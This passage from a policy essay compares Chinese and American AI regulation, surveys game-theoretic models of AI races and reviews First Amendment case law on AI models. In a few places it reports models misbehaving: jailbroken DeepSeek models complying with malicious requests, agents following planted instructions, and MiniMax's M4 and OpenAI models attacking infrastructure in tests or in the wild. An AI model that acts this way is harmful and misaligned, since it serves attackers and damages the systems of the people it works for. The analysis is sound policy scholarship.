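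Regulators also learned from this work. When they first met companies to discuss algorithms in 2022, they had only a crude understanding of the technology. They know it much better after years of designing tests and reviewing results, and Sheehan thinks this has made enforcement faster and more reasonable. CAISI could learn the same way from the testing it already does.

Beijing has also relaxed its rules when it felt behind. The Carnegie paper finds a cycle in which Chinese leaders tighten control when they are confident about technology and the economy, and loosen it when they are not. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, during a severe economic slowdown in China. The CAC's first draft of the generative AI regulation, in April 2023, would have required developers to ensure the "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" of all training data and outputs, which was impossible. Scholars objected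 in public and companies such as Baidu lobbied in private, and the final version that July was much less strict. The government also put off its plans for a comprehensive AI law.

The scholar Zhang Linghan summed up the mood by titling an analysis of the change "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security". Opponents of regulation in Washington say much the same thing. Chinese leaders evidently believe premise 2, at least for strict rules, and acted on it.

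### Written rules and actual enforcement

Someone who reads only the regulations could easily overestimate the burden on Chinese companies. Carnegie notes that many provisions were too vague to enforce, such as a requirement that recommendation algorithms "actively transmit positive energy". Approvals also sped up. Companies filed 238 generative AI services with the CAC in 2024, up from 64 in 2023. Some of the rise must reflect companies having more services to register, and the 2023 rules applied for only part of that year, so the figures don't measure how much easier approval became.

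Officials can also be harsher on developers than the written rules require. After DeepSeek's success in early 2025, provincial officials reportedly began screening investors before they could meet its leadership and told headhunters to stop recruiting its staff. Some employees reportedly handed in their passports because they had access to information that might count as a state secret. No AI regulation requires these measures, which probably slow a developer more than a labelling rule does because they interfere with fundraising and with contact between researchers.

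These informal controls make the total burden very hard to measure. An American company can learn most of what the state can demand of it by reading SB 53, but a Chinese company has to guess what officials will want next year. Carnegie suggests that some companies there may now hesitate to depart from unwritten norms even in their own safety policies.

### What Chinese companies do about safety

Chinese developers have done less than the leading American ones to show that they manage catastrophic risk. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, gave DeepSeek and Z.ai failing grades overall in its *AI Safety Index Summer 2025* (2025). No Chinese company made the top three in the next edition, in December 2025. Reviewers for the institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found Z.ai more transparent than its Chinese peers and credited it with some safety research.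 These ratings reward publication, so they may miss work that a company does privately or at a regulator's request.

Around the time of DeepSeek's breakthrough, sixteen companies announced domestic safety commitments similar to those that companies from many countries had made in Seoul in May 2024. A few weeks later, a group of Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) examines the association, which describes itself as China's counterpart to the government safety institutes in Britain and elsewhere.

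DeepSeek published a more detailed policy on December 3, 2026. It covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026) describes how the company sorts unreleased models into three tiers:

- L1 models are less capable in the relevant field than the strongest open-weight models. DeepSeek can publish their weights after an ordinary safety assessment.
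- L2 models match or exceed the strongest open-weight models but not the best restricted ones. They need extra analysis, safeguards and the approval of a new ethics committee.
- L3 models match or exceed the frontier. They also need the committee's approval, and DeepSeek will publish their weights only if an assessment finds a sufficient margin of safety.

*DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (刘, 2026) reports that when DeepSeek plans to publish a model, it tests the model without the safeguards that run on its own servers. This is sensible, because those safeguards don't come with the weights. A weakness of the tiers is that they compare a model with what other developers have released, so a model moves down a tier when a rival publishes something stronger, even though the model is as dangerous as before. The FRONTIER Act's exception for help that is already publicly available has much the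 same flaw. If every developer used a scale like DeepSeek's, each release would make the next one easier to justify.

The policy is also voluntary, and 刘 cautions that nobody yet knows whether companies will keep such promises when they conflict with commercial interests. There are some signs that they will. *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026) reports that MiniMax withheld some capabilities from the public version of its M4 model after tests in which M4 broke published encryption schemes and attacked the company's infrastructure. Ma writes for the Global Times, a state newspaper that wants Chinese companies to look responsible, but a company is unlikely to invent an attack on its own systems to please the government.

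Independent tests of safeguards have had worse results. In September 2025 CAISI reported that DeepSeek's most secure model at the time complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, which is wording that gets around a model's safeguards. The American models tested complied with 8 percent. Agents built on the DeepSeek model were also 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions planted to divert them from their task.

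In the same evaluation, CAISI found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did. These models are more than a year old, but the results suggest that a Chinese developer can satisfy its government's extensive content rules and still release a model that will help almost any criminal who words the request properly.

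### What American legislators can learn from China

Sheehan concludes from China's record that regulation and competition are compatible. The record is evidence against the idea that any serious rule would make a country fall behind in AI. Chinese companies got close to the frontier even though they had to pass thousands of test questions and screen their training data, so it is hard to believe that publishing a safety framework would ruin their American competitors.

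But we can't tell how far Chinese developers would have got without the rules. They might have caught up sooner, and the companies that left generative AI might have produced something good. If, as Carnegie describes, Beijing tightens its rules when Chinese companies are doing well and relaxes them when they fall behind, strict rules and rapid progress will tend to appear together even if the rules slow companies down.

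We can also learn little from the Chinese rules about the burden of rules on catastrophic risk, because complying with them takes such different work. A company can test a model's political answers with a long list of questions and filter out the bad ones. Finding out whether a model would help a novice make a weapon takes experts and controlled studies. And the Chinese tests apply only when a model is released to the public, whereas a rule on training or internal use could slow the research itself.

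The current American lead in AI already reflects any slowdown caused by China's existing rules. A new American rule would shrink that lead by however much it slowed American developers, unless Beijing added to the burden on its own developers at the same time. Changes in each country's rules therefore matter more to the race than how much each regulates now, and the fact that China already has many rules doesn't mean the United States can add new ones without losing ground.

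## Whether staying ahead makes the outcome safer

Premise 4 is that losing the lead to China would be worse than the risk a safety rule removes. Nobody can test this directly, because no country has yet won or lost an AI race. Most of the evidence comes from arguments about the benefits a lead could bring and from mathematical models of races.

### What a lead could buy

Anthropic argues in its paper on scenarios for 2028 that democracies should lead in AI because the leading countries can shape its rules and norms. This seems right but incomplete. If other countries want the best models, the supplier can ask them to accept safety conditions in return. A country with much better AI could also defend its networks better and might deter rivals from attacking it.

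The main safety benefit of a lead is time. If the best Chinese models are seven months behind, American developers could stop improving theirs for seven months, work only on safety, and still be level with China at the end. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) uses a scenario in which development at full speed has a 75 percent chance of ending in catastrophe and a 12-month pause near the start cuts this to 40 percent. By the same formula, a seven-month pause would cut it to about 54 percent. The 75 and 40 percent figures are judgements by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan assumed the link to a 12-month pause, so these estimates only illustrate what a lead might be worth.

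A pause helps only if people learn something useful during it. In Gan's model, slowing down would raise the risk if people learned nothing from safety research, because the world would spend longer with dangerous AI systems. Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* also warns that badly implemented pauses could do more harm than good.

A lead provides this kind of safety only if someone gives up part of it to make AI safer, and a safety rule is one way to do that. A politician who opposes every such rule to preserve the lead can't also count the safety it might have provided as a benefit of having the lead.

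A defender of premise 4 could reply that the country should save its lead for the most dangerous stage. Gan's scenario partly supports this, because three-quarters of the hazard comes in the last three months of an 18-month race. But a thief might copy the best model's weights before then, and officials who have never required tests or reports may not notice when the dangerous stage begins.

An American developer that paused alone for seven months might stay level with China, but it would fall far behind its American competitors. Only a rule or an agreement that covers all American developers would let the country use its lead to pause.

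### How racing can make everyone less safe

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues that a race to build AI far beyond human ability has three dangers: the United States might lose, the race might cause a war, and people might lose control of the AI no matter who wins.

AI could make war more likely, which weakens the case for deterrence. Governments can't count AI capability the way they count planes and missiles, so two countries might both believe that they would win a war. A country might also fear that its rival's AI will soon find its submarines or stop its missiles, and strike before that happens. The political scientist James Fearon doubts that even a superhuman AI could overcome the countermeasures. But the fear alone could make a crisis more dangerous, and a bigger American lead would give China more reason to be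 afraid.

Rendall and colleagues also think China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. If they are right, an all-out American effort to get there first could prompt China to start racing.

An accident by the leader can harm everyone, including people in rival countries. Since the leader has the most capable models, new dangers will often appear there first. In July 2026, for example, models belonging to OpenAI, a US company, attacked Hugging Face. A follower can also cause a disaster, especially if it releases a dangerous open-weight model with weak safeguards. Staying ahead of a careless rival does not stop it from reaching the same capability a few months later.

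There is a little experimental evidence on how competitors behave. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports a study in which people chose between safe and unsafe development in a simplified race. Players were much more likely to choose the unsafe option if their rival had just done so, and falling behind also led to unsafe choices. The effect of falling behind could support either side of the argument. A rule that let China catch up might make American developers less careful, but a growing American lead might do the same to Chinese developers. A game among volunteers is also weak evidence about governments and large companies.

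### Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, use a simple model to examine the worry about careless racing. In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

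A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI succeeds, where *e* measures enmity between teams. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that nobody knows anyone's capability, including their own. All the teams then choose the same *s* in equilibrium, which means that no team can do better by changing its choice alone. Each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount *ε*, two things change:

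- Its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Each extra win is worth *s* × *e*, because the team's own success replaces a rival's.
- The chance of a disaster rises by *ε* in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which costs *ε*/*n*.

The teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost, so *se*/*μ* = 1/*n*, which gives a safety level of *s* = *μ*/(*en*). If *μ*/(*en*) is more than 1, they choose full safety.

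| Teams (*n*) | Enmity (*e*) | Maximum capability (*μ*) | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1 | 60% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% |

More teams and more enmity make a disaster more likely. A higher *μ* makes it less likely, because capability then matters more than corner-cutting.

The case in which all teams know each other's capabilities is closer to the question about China. Suppose the leader is ahead of the second team by *d* and chooses safety *s*. To overtake it, the second team must cut its own safety to just below *s* − *d*. Its payoff would then be about *s* − *d*, compared with *s*(1 − *e*) if it let the leader win, so overtaking is worthwhile only if *s* is greater than *d*/*e*. The leader therefore chooses *s* = *d*/*e*, or full safety if its lead is big enough.

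The model formalizes the idea that a developer can use its lead to be safer. When enmity *e* is 0.5, a lead *d* of 0.1 lets the leader be 20 percent safe, and a lead of 0.5 lets it be completely safe. Opponents of heavy rules have a good argument here, because if a government forced the leader to be safer than *d*/*e*, a less careful rival would have a reason to overtake it. But halving the enmity allows as much extra safety as doubling the lead, so diplomacy can make the leader safer just as moving faster can.

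Knowing more about rivals can make this race more dangerous. With two teams, full enmity and *μ* = 1, the chance of disaster is 67 percent when all capabilities are public, compared with 50 percent when nobody knows them. When two teams know they are nearly level, the leader can take very few precautions without falling behind.

The teams in this model choose only once, so no team can watch its rival slow down and then do the same. Each gain in safety also reduces speed by the same amount, whereas in practice some safety work, such as protecting model weights, can preserve a lead. Only the winner can cause a disaster in the model, so a careless team that falls behind does no harm.

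### Why firms may race at a loss

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do a wide range of intellectual work at least as well as people. Each firm divides scarce resources between speed and safety. Speed improves its chance of building AGI first, while safety lowers the risk of doom but delays AGI. They find that when the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed and the risk of doom rises.

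The number of firms also matters. Below a critical number, firms expect to gain from building AGI, but above it they race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explains that they do this "because other firms are racing" (UChicago Harris, 2026). A catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it took part, so it might as well try to win.

Governments may be reasoning in a similar way. Tan notes in *The Suicide Region* that standard investment theory predicts delay when a technology is very uncertain, yet the United States and China are speeding up even though both acknowledge that AI could cause a global catastrophe.

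In the model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but it can also make AGI safer when there are few firms, because each can do more safety work as well as move faster. Limits on computing power could therefore make developers less careful in some markets. The model also predicts that if one firm makes a believable commitment to go slower, its competitors will slow down too. If China responded in this way, an American safety rule would shrink the American lead by less than its effect on American developers suggests. But the model describes profit-seeking firms, and a government that fears military defeat may respond quite differently.

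### When a leader would choose to wait

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that each choose a speed between 0 and 1 and can change it at any time, including in response to each other. A safety threshold, which stands for progress in safety research and institutions, rises at a fixed speed *g* below 1. There is no danger while the best model stays at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster can strike at any moment and end both firms' profits for good.

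A firm's profit grows at rate *α* as its own capability rises and shrinks at rate *β* as its rival's does. The firms can race at full speed, or they can pace, which means keeping level with the threshold. The outcome depends on *λ*, which measures how dangerous it is to start racing from the threshold:

- If *λ* is below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), racing is an equilibrium and permanent pacing is not.
- If *λ* is between that and (1 − *g*)*α*, both racing and pacing are equilibria.
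- If *λ* is above (1 − *g*)*α*, pacing is an equilibrium and permanent racing is not.

There are two cutoffs because a firm loses more by slowing down alone than by slowing down together with its rival. When both firms slow down, each loses some growth but benefits from its rival's slowness, so its net loss is *α* − *β* for each unit of capability. A firm that slows down alone loses the full *α*.

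One of the paper's examples has *α* = 2, *β* = 1, *g* = 0.5 and *λ* = 0.9, which is between the cutoffs of 0.5 and 1. If the firms start level with each other and with the threshold, each gets a payoff of 0.40 if both pace and about 0.345 if both race. But a firm with a small lead gets only about 0.340 if it slows down while its rival keeps racing, so it races. Both firms would be better off if both paced, but neither can bring that about alone.

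The model also predicts that a leader may pause and let its rival catch up if its best AI system is only slightly above the safety threshold. If safety has fallen far behind, the leader loses too much by waiting and never stops racing. This is a reason to use some of the lead before the last stage, because by then the leader may no longer want to stop.

Secrecy makes pacing harder. If firms can hide new models for a while before releasing them, a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before the others respond. In the middle range of danger, pacing then generally survives only if that delay is short enough. Information helps here because firms can respond to what they see, but it does harm in Armstrong and colleagues' model, where teams choose only once.

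Fudenberg and Koh think their results might apply to the United States and China. But in their model, safety advances at the same speed no matter how much anyone spends on it, so the model can't show what happens if a rule makes developers do more safety research.

### How much rivalry adds

Gan tries to estimate how much faster companies develop AI because they are rivals. Gan models three developers in one country racing from an AI system that can automate machine learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer chooses what share of its computing power to use for making its AI more capable. Finishing a year before a rival multiplies a company's odds of winning the main commercial prize by 2.5 relative to that rival. A catastrophe at any company destroys the value of all three.

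A company will accept a month's delay only if the delay reduces the hazard enough. If one rule set the pace for everyone, the required reduction would be 0.25 percent a month, to offset the delay in income. A racing company bears only a third of the hazard it adds, so its required reduction triples to 0.75 percent. Delay also sets it back in the contest for the prize, which adds 7.5 percentage points. The total is about 8.3 percent a month, 33 times the reduction required under a common rule.

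| Scenario | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Three companies race | 75% |
| One company slows to the pace of the common rule, and its rivals respond as they like | 57% |
| All three race, but each must put 25 percent of its compute into safety, up from 5 percent | 54% |
| A common rule that may delay arrival by at most 12 months | 47% |
| A common rule with no limit on delay | 6% |

The race takes 18 months, and the common rule with no limit extends it to 69. Restraint by one company achieves only 27 percent of what the same restraint achieves when it binds every company. A required safety share reduces the risk considerably, even though companies then race harder, which offsets part of the gain.

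The exact percentages depend heavily on Gan's starting assumptions. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent, the common rule lowers it to 3.8 percent, a fall of 21 points instead of 69. If the chance is below about 11.8 percent, the model gives no reason for companies to put half their compute into research, as Gan assumes they do. Surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5 to 10 percent, although the questions were not specifically about a race at full speed. Gan also leaves out foreign competitors and income from customers during the race.

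These models support the claim that racing makes developers less careful. They are much less useful for assessing premise 4, because none of them includes the possibility that a Chinese victory would be worse than an American one.

### Weighing a rule against the lead

An illustrative calculation can include that difference. Let *q* now be the chance that the United States wins the race, and let *pU* and *pC* be the chances of disaster after an American win and a Chinese win. Let a disaster count as a harm of 1, an American win without disaster as 0, and a Chinese win without disaster as *h*. A rule cuts *pU* by Δ but also cuts the chance of an American win from *q* to *q* − *δ*.

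The benefit arises when the United States still wins, so it is (*q* − *δ*)Δ. The cost arises in the share *δ* of cases where China wins because of the rule. The expected harm there is *pC* + (1 − *pC*)*h* instead of *pU*. The rule therefore pays if:

(*q* − *δ*)Δ > *δ*(*pC* + (1 − *pC*)*h* − *pU*)

Suppose *q* = 0.8, Δ = 0.01, *pU* = 0.10, *pC* = 0.15 and *h* = 0.3. If the rule lowers the chance of an American win by two percentage points, its benefit is 0.0078 and its harm is 0.0061, so it is worth adopting. At three points, the benefit is 0.0077 and the harm is 0.0092, so it is not. The break-even point is about 2.5 points.

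To apply this to a real rule, we have to convert days of delay into chances of winning. Suppose that a seven-month lead gives the United States an 80 percent chance, no lead gives it 50 percent, and each day of lead adds equally to the chance. A rule that delays the United States by four days then lowers its chance of winning by about 0.6 points, and is worth having if it cuts the risk of disaster by just over 0.2 points. A 45-day delay is justified only if the rule cuts the risk by about 2.7 points, more than a quarter of the assumed 10 percent. Light rules therefore need only a small safety benefit to pass this test, but the required benefit grows with the delay, so slow rules have to be very effective.

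The evidence behind the inputs is uneven.

| Input | What we know |
|---|---|
| Chance of an American win (*q*) | American developers lead by several months and have far more compute, but nobody can say what probability this implies, or exactly what counts as winning. |
| Loss of that chance (*δ*) | There are rough estimates of delay in days. Turning days into a probability is guesswork. |
| Risk the rule removes (Δ) | Nobody has measured this for any rule. |
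| Disaster risk after an American win (*pU*) | Opinions range from the researchers' 5 to 10 percent to the AI Futures Project's 75 percent at full speed. |
| Disaster risk after a Chinese win (*pC*) | Chinese models have had weaker safeguards in tests, which suggests a higher risk, but those tests mostly concerned misuse. |
| Harm of a Chinese win without disaster (*h*) | This is mainly a judgement about politics and values. |

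The result depends heavily on the last input, *h*. If *h* is 0.1, the rule is worth adopting even if it lowers the chance of an American win by up to 5.5 percentage points, but if *h* is 0.6, that limit falls to 1.4 points. Two people who agree about the technology can therefore disagree about the rule because they assume different values of *h*.

The calculation also assumes that an American rule has no effect on how careful China is. If the rule eased the race enough to lower *pC* by one point, it would barely be worthwhile even at the three-point loss. But the rule could also raise *pC* if Chinese developers saw a chance to overtake and neglected safety to do so.

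### Slowing down together with China

The conflict between safety and the lead disappears if both countries slow down equally. Then *δ* is zero, so any rule that reduces the risk at all passes the test. The investor David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, assumes this won't happen. He said an AI regulator would "handicap the U.S. relative to China, which will not adopt the same constraints" (Fortune, 2026).

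In 2024, the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner called the hope for a safety treaty "fanciful," as quoted in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, which disputes the usual account of the race. But *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. In its model, a government either pauses completely or races with a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. A country sure of winning has more reason to race than one that isn't, so a large American lead could make Washington less willing to make a deal.

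So far the United States and China have agreed mostly to talk. When Xi visited Washington in September 2026, they set up a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are nearly identical except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for it, and Beijing calls it AI. ABC News adds that the two governments agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. On November 11, *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reported Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's announcement that the dialogue had begun.

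An incident channel could keep either country from mistaking an escaped model for a deliberate attack, which would reduce the danger of war that Rendall and colleagues describe. It would not slow either country's developers, but it may help build the trust that a stronger agreement would need. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, less enmity makes the race safer even without a treaty.

A stronger agreement would need verification. Inspectors could look for large data centres, which are hard to hide, and check how many chips they hold. But if algorithms keep getting six times as efficient every year, a cap on computing power would allow six times as much progress after one year, so the two sides would have to keep lowering it. Inspectors would also need access to unreleased models. Fudenberg and Koh's result on secrecy implies that inspectors must detect cheating before it produces a useful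 lead. American companies and the Pentagon might resist that much access as strongly as Beijing would.

### Agreements between companies

American companies could slow down together without waiting for China, and some of their leaders say they want to. After Amodei called for a slower pace in September 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind joined Altman and Musk in supporting the idea. Fudenberg and Koh report that more than 1,300 computer scientists signed a letter asking the US government to support international work on the tools for slowing down.

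AI companies that call for regulation may be acting partly in their own interest. Bueno de Mesquita told UChicago Harris that firms may support industry-wide rules because these reduce the pressure to sacrifice safety to keep up with rivals. Critics warn that government intervention could mainly protect the companies that are already ahead.

On September 29, the chip designer Nvidia and five AI developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each promised internal controls on its models, a team to check that the controls work, an outside auditor and an independent board committee to oversee the results. The accord is voluntary, has no penalties and doesn't limit how fast the companies develop AI. Gan concludes that the audits could lower the risk but would not slow the race, because each company would still gain as much from going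 faster. A voluntary promise to slow down would not hold, since each company would gain by breaking it.

Antitrust law is another obstacle. It forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrict competition, and a promise to delay better products looks a lot like such an agreement. Gan, citing the law firm Crowell & Moring, notes that even the accord may raise antitrust concerns, because its signatories promise to "meet regularly to establish standards". Regular private meetings about how fast to release models would be riskier.

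Companies can probably work together on testing and audits with less legal risk. Gan notes that the Justice Department already judges qualifying research ventures and standard-setting under the "rule of reason", which weighs harm to competition against benefits.

An agreement on speed would be much harder to defend in court, but it reduces the risk most in Gan's model. Gan sees a case for treating pacing and safety standards differently from agreements on prices or output, but does not claim that an antitrust exemption would be harmless. Congress could avoid the problem by setting the pace in a statute, since obeying the same law is not a conspiracy. A statute would also bind companies that refused to join a voluntary agreement. It would not bind Chinese developers, so Congress would still have to decide how much of the U.S. lead to give up.

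## When a rule about AI models restricts speech

Premise 5 is that rules on models restrict speech, or give officials power over it. Whether a rule restricts speech depends mostly on what it controls. A duty to guard a model's weights has almost nothing to do with speech, but a duty to make a model refuse certain questions limits what people can read. Many rules fall between these two, and courts have settled very little about them.

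### Whose speech, and what kind

A model has no First Amendment rights, but its developer and users do. The developer chooses the training data, the tone and the topics to refuse. Users write prompts and may publish the answers. They also read the answers, and the Supreme Court has long protected a right to receive information. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), it struck down a law that required Americans to ask for delivery of "communist political propaganda" from abroad. Dobson Santiago (2026) points out in *The Listener's First Amendment* that the people who wanted to read the material could win even though the foreign governments that sent it had doubtful rights of their own.

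At a September panel held by the Congressional Internet Caucus Academy (2026), Corbin Barthold of NetChoice, a trade association of internet companies, ranked listeners' speech rights first and developers' last. He said that Aristotle is dead and may have no rights, but Americans have a right to read him. Megan Iorio of the Electronic Privacy Information Center was more cautious, and thought that much of what developers do to build a chatbot isn't expressive.

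People claim First Amendment protection for four different things.

| Possible speech | Reason to protect it | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Source code, which programmers write and read | Programmers use it to explain ideas to each other | It also operates machines |
| Weights | Publishing them lets other people study and use the model | Nobody can read them |
| A model's answers | People learn from them and argue with them | No human chose the words |
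| A developer's choices about how the model answers | They resemble an editor's decisions | Nobody plans most of a model's behaviour in detail |

### How courts test a law

The First Amendment doesn't apply to every law that affects a company that produces text. A fire code for data centres regulates buildings, whatever the computers inside produce. If a law does restrict speech, judges ask whether it is content-based, which means that it applies because of the subject or message. A ban on discussing virology is content-based. A law that applies regardless of what is said, such as a limit on the volume of loudspeakers, is content-neutral.

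Content-based laws normally face strict scrutiny, so the government must show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) says that laws rarely survive this test. Content-neutral laws face intermediate scrutiny, which many survive. These laws must serve an important government interest unrelated to suppressing speech, and must not burden much more speech than necessary.

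Judges are especially suspicious of prior restraint, a government order or licence requirement that stops speech before publication. It lets an official keep something from the public before anyone outside the government has judged whether it is dangerous. When the state instead punishes someone after publication, that person gets a trial, and the public has had a chance to read the material.

Laws on frontier models also single out a few companies, which can cause a separate First Amendment problem. In 1983 the Supreme Court struck down a Minnesota tax on ink and paper, partly because an exemption meant that only a handful of the largest newspapers paid it. A compute or revenue threshold looks somewhat similar. But Minnesota had no good reason to tax newspapers differently from other businesses, while a legislature can argue that the most capable models are the most dangerous.

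### Source code: *Bernstein* and *Junger*

In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle and wanted to share it. The government treated encryption as a sensitive export, so he needed permission from the State Department, which refused. Bernstein sued, and in 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled 2–1 in his favour. Judge Betty Fletcher compared source code to a mathematician's equations. She objected that officials could hold up publication indefinitely "with no clear criteria for review", according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Federal appeals court strikes down encryption policy*.

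In *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999), the Ninth Circuit judges expressly left aside object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs, so the common summary of the case as "code is speech" is too broad. The ruling also has no legal force. The court withdrew the opinion by order that September so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case, and the dispute ended before they ruled.

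Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, challenged the same kind of export rule because he wanted to post encryption programs online. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit agreed that the First Amendment protects source code, since programmers use it to exchange ideas. But the court applied only intermediate scrutiny and said judges should consider what the code can do when weighing the government's interest.

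That protection may be weak. A year later, in *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, the Second Circuit accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech but still upheld an order against distributing it, because the order targeted what the program did.

### Data and editorial choice: *Sorrell* and *Moody*

*Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011) concerned records of which doctors prescribed which drugs. Pharmacies sold the records to data companies, and drug makers used the resulting reports to plan sales visits. Vermont banned the use of the records for marketing unless the doctor consented, but allowed other uses, such as research. The Supreme Court struck down the law six to three because it disfavoured one kind of message and one kind of speaker.

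The Court saw a strong argument that the records were speech, but it said the law would fail even if they were an ordinary commodity. *Sorrell* therefore doesn't settle whether all data, or a file of weights, is speech. The case would matter more for a rule about training data. If Congress banned training models on published papers about dangerous viruses, developers could argue that the ban restricted the use of information because of its subject. They could not make that argument against a cap on training compute.

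*Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) concerned Florida and Texas laws that limited how social media companies could remove or demote posts. The Supreme Court sent both cases back because the lower courts had not considered everything the laws covered. A majority also explained that a platform makes protected editorial choices when it applies its own standards to what appears in a feed. It did not decide whether the same protection applies when an algorithm responds only to users' behaviour.

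Justice Amy Coney Barrett joined the majority in *Moody* but wrote separately about AI. She doubted whether a human being makes an expressive choice about any particular post when a platform tells an AI tool to remove "hateful" posts and the tool uses a language model to decide what is hateful. A developer that decides its model should be funny, or should refuse to write malware, has a fairly good claim to First Amendment protection under *Moody*. The claim is weaker for an individual answer that nobody at the company expected.

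Lower courts may read *Moody* narrowly. In August 2026 a federal court in San Jose treated a platform's decision to block speech as protected but its decision to recommend speech as unprotected. Techdirt's *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment* (2026) criticises this distinction. If judges applied the distinction to chatbots, a developer might have more protection for its model's refusals than for the model's answers.

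### Chatbot answers: *Garcia* and the cases of 2026

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself after months of intimate exchanges with a companion chatbot. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued its maker, Character Technologies, which argued that its users had a First Amendment right to receive the chatbot's words. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway accepted that the company could assert its users' rights but was "not prepared" to hold at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech. She let claims about the product's design proceed.

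The case settled in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the ruling. Conway only postponed deciding whether the chatbot's output was speech, so the ruling is also weaker than headlines such as Akin Gump's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* suggest. In the same month as Conway's ruling, a Georgia judge applied the ordinary rules for publishers to a defamation suit against OpenAI. The plaintiff lost partly because, as a public figure, he had to meet a First Amendment standard of fault. That judge also did not decide whether the output was speech.

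The closest thing to an appellate ruling in 2026 concerned a Minnesota law that took effect in August. It bars companies from letting users create realistic images that add an intimate body part to a photo of an identifiable person. xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, called the law an overbroad, content-based ban. MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026) reports that a district judge refused to suspend the law because xAI had waited too long and had not shown irreparable harm. On October 2 the Eighth Circuit suspended the law during the appeal, in a one-sentence order that gave no reasons, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026).

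Judges normally consider who is likely to win before granting such an order, so the order is a small sign in xAI's favour, though it isn't a ruling that AI images are speech. In February the same court declined to suspend Minnesota's law on election deepfakes, as The Volokh Conspiracy's *No Preliminary Injunction in Challenge to Minnesota Election Deepfake Law* (2026) reports.

### Does speech need a speaker?

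Scholars disagree about whether words can be speech if no human meant them. *Intentionally Unintentional* (Atkinson, Hwang and Morrison, 2025) argues that models lack intentions, so their outputs are not speech, which means users have no right to receive them. The legal scholars Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson argued in 2023 that the First Amendment does cover AI output, largely because of its readers' rights. Lyons (2026), in *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?*, also concludes that the amendment protects many chatbot answers. The digital rights group EFF adds that an answer often reflects the instructions of the human who asked for it.

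*Lamont* only partly helps those who want AI output protected. Listeners there could win without relying on the sender's rights, but a human had written the propaganda. Dobson Santiago responds by asking whether the output carried meaning for its reader. That test seems too generous by itself, because a heart monitor's display also carries meaning, and nobody thinks regulators need a compelling interest to require that it be accurate. Dobson Santiago therefore excludes a system's functional design from protection, but admits that a chatbot's design and its words are often the same thing.

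A legislature would be unwise to assume that courts will treat chatbots' answers as unprotected speech. Hundreds of millions of people now use chatbots to learn about politics, medicine and science, and if a judge denied the answers all protection, a state could ban those that criticise its governor.

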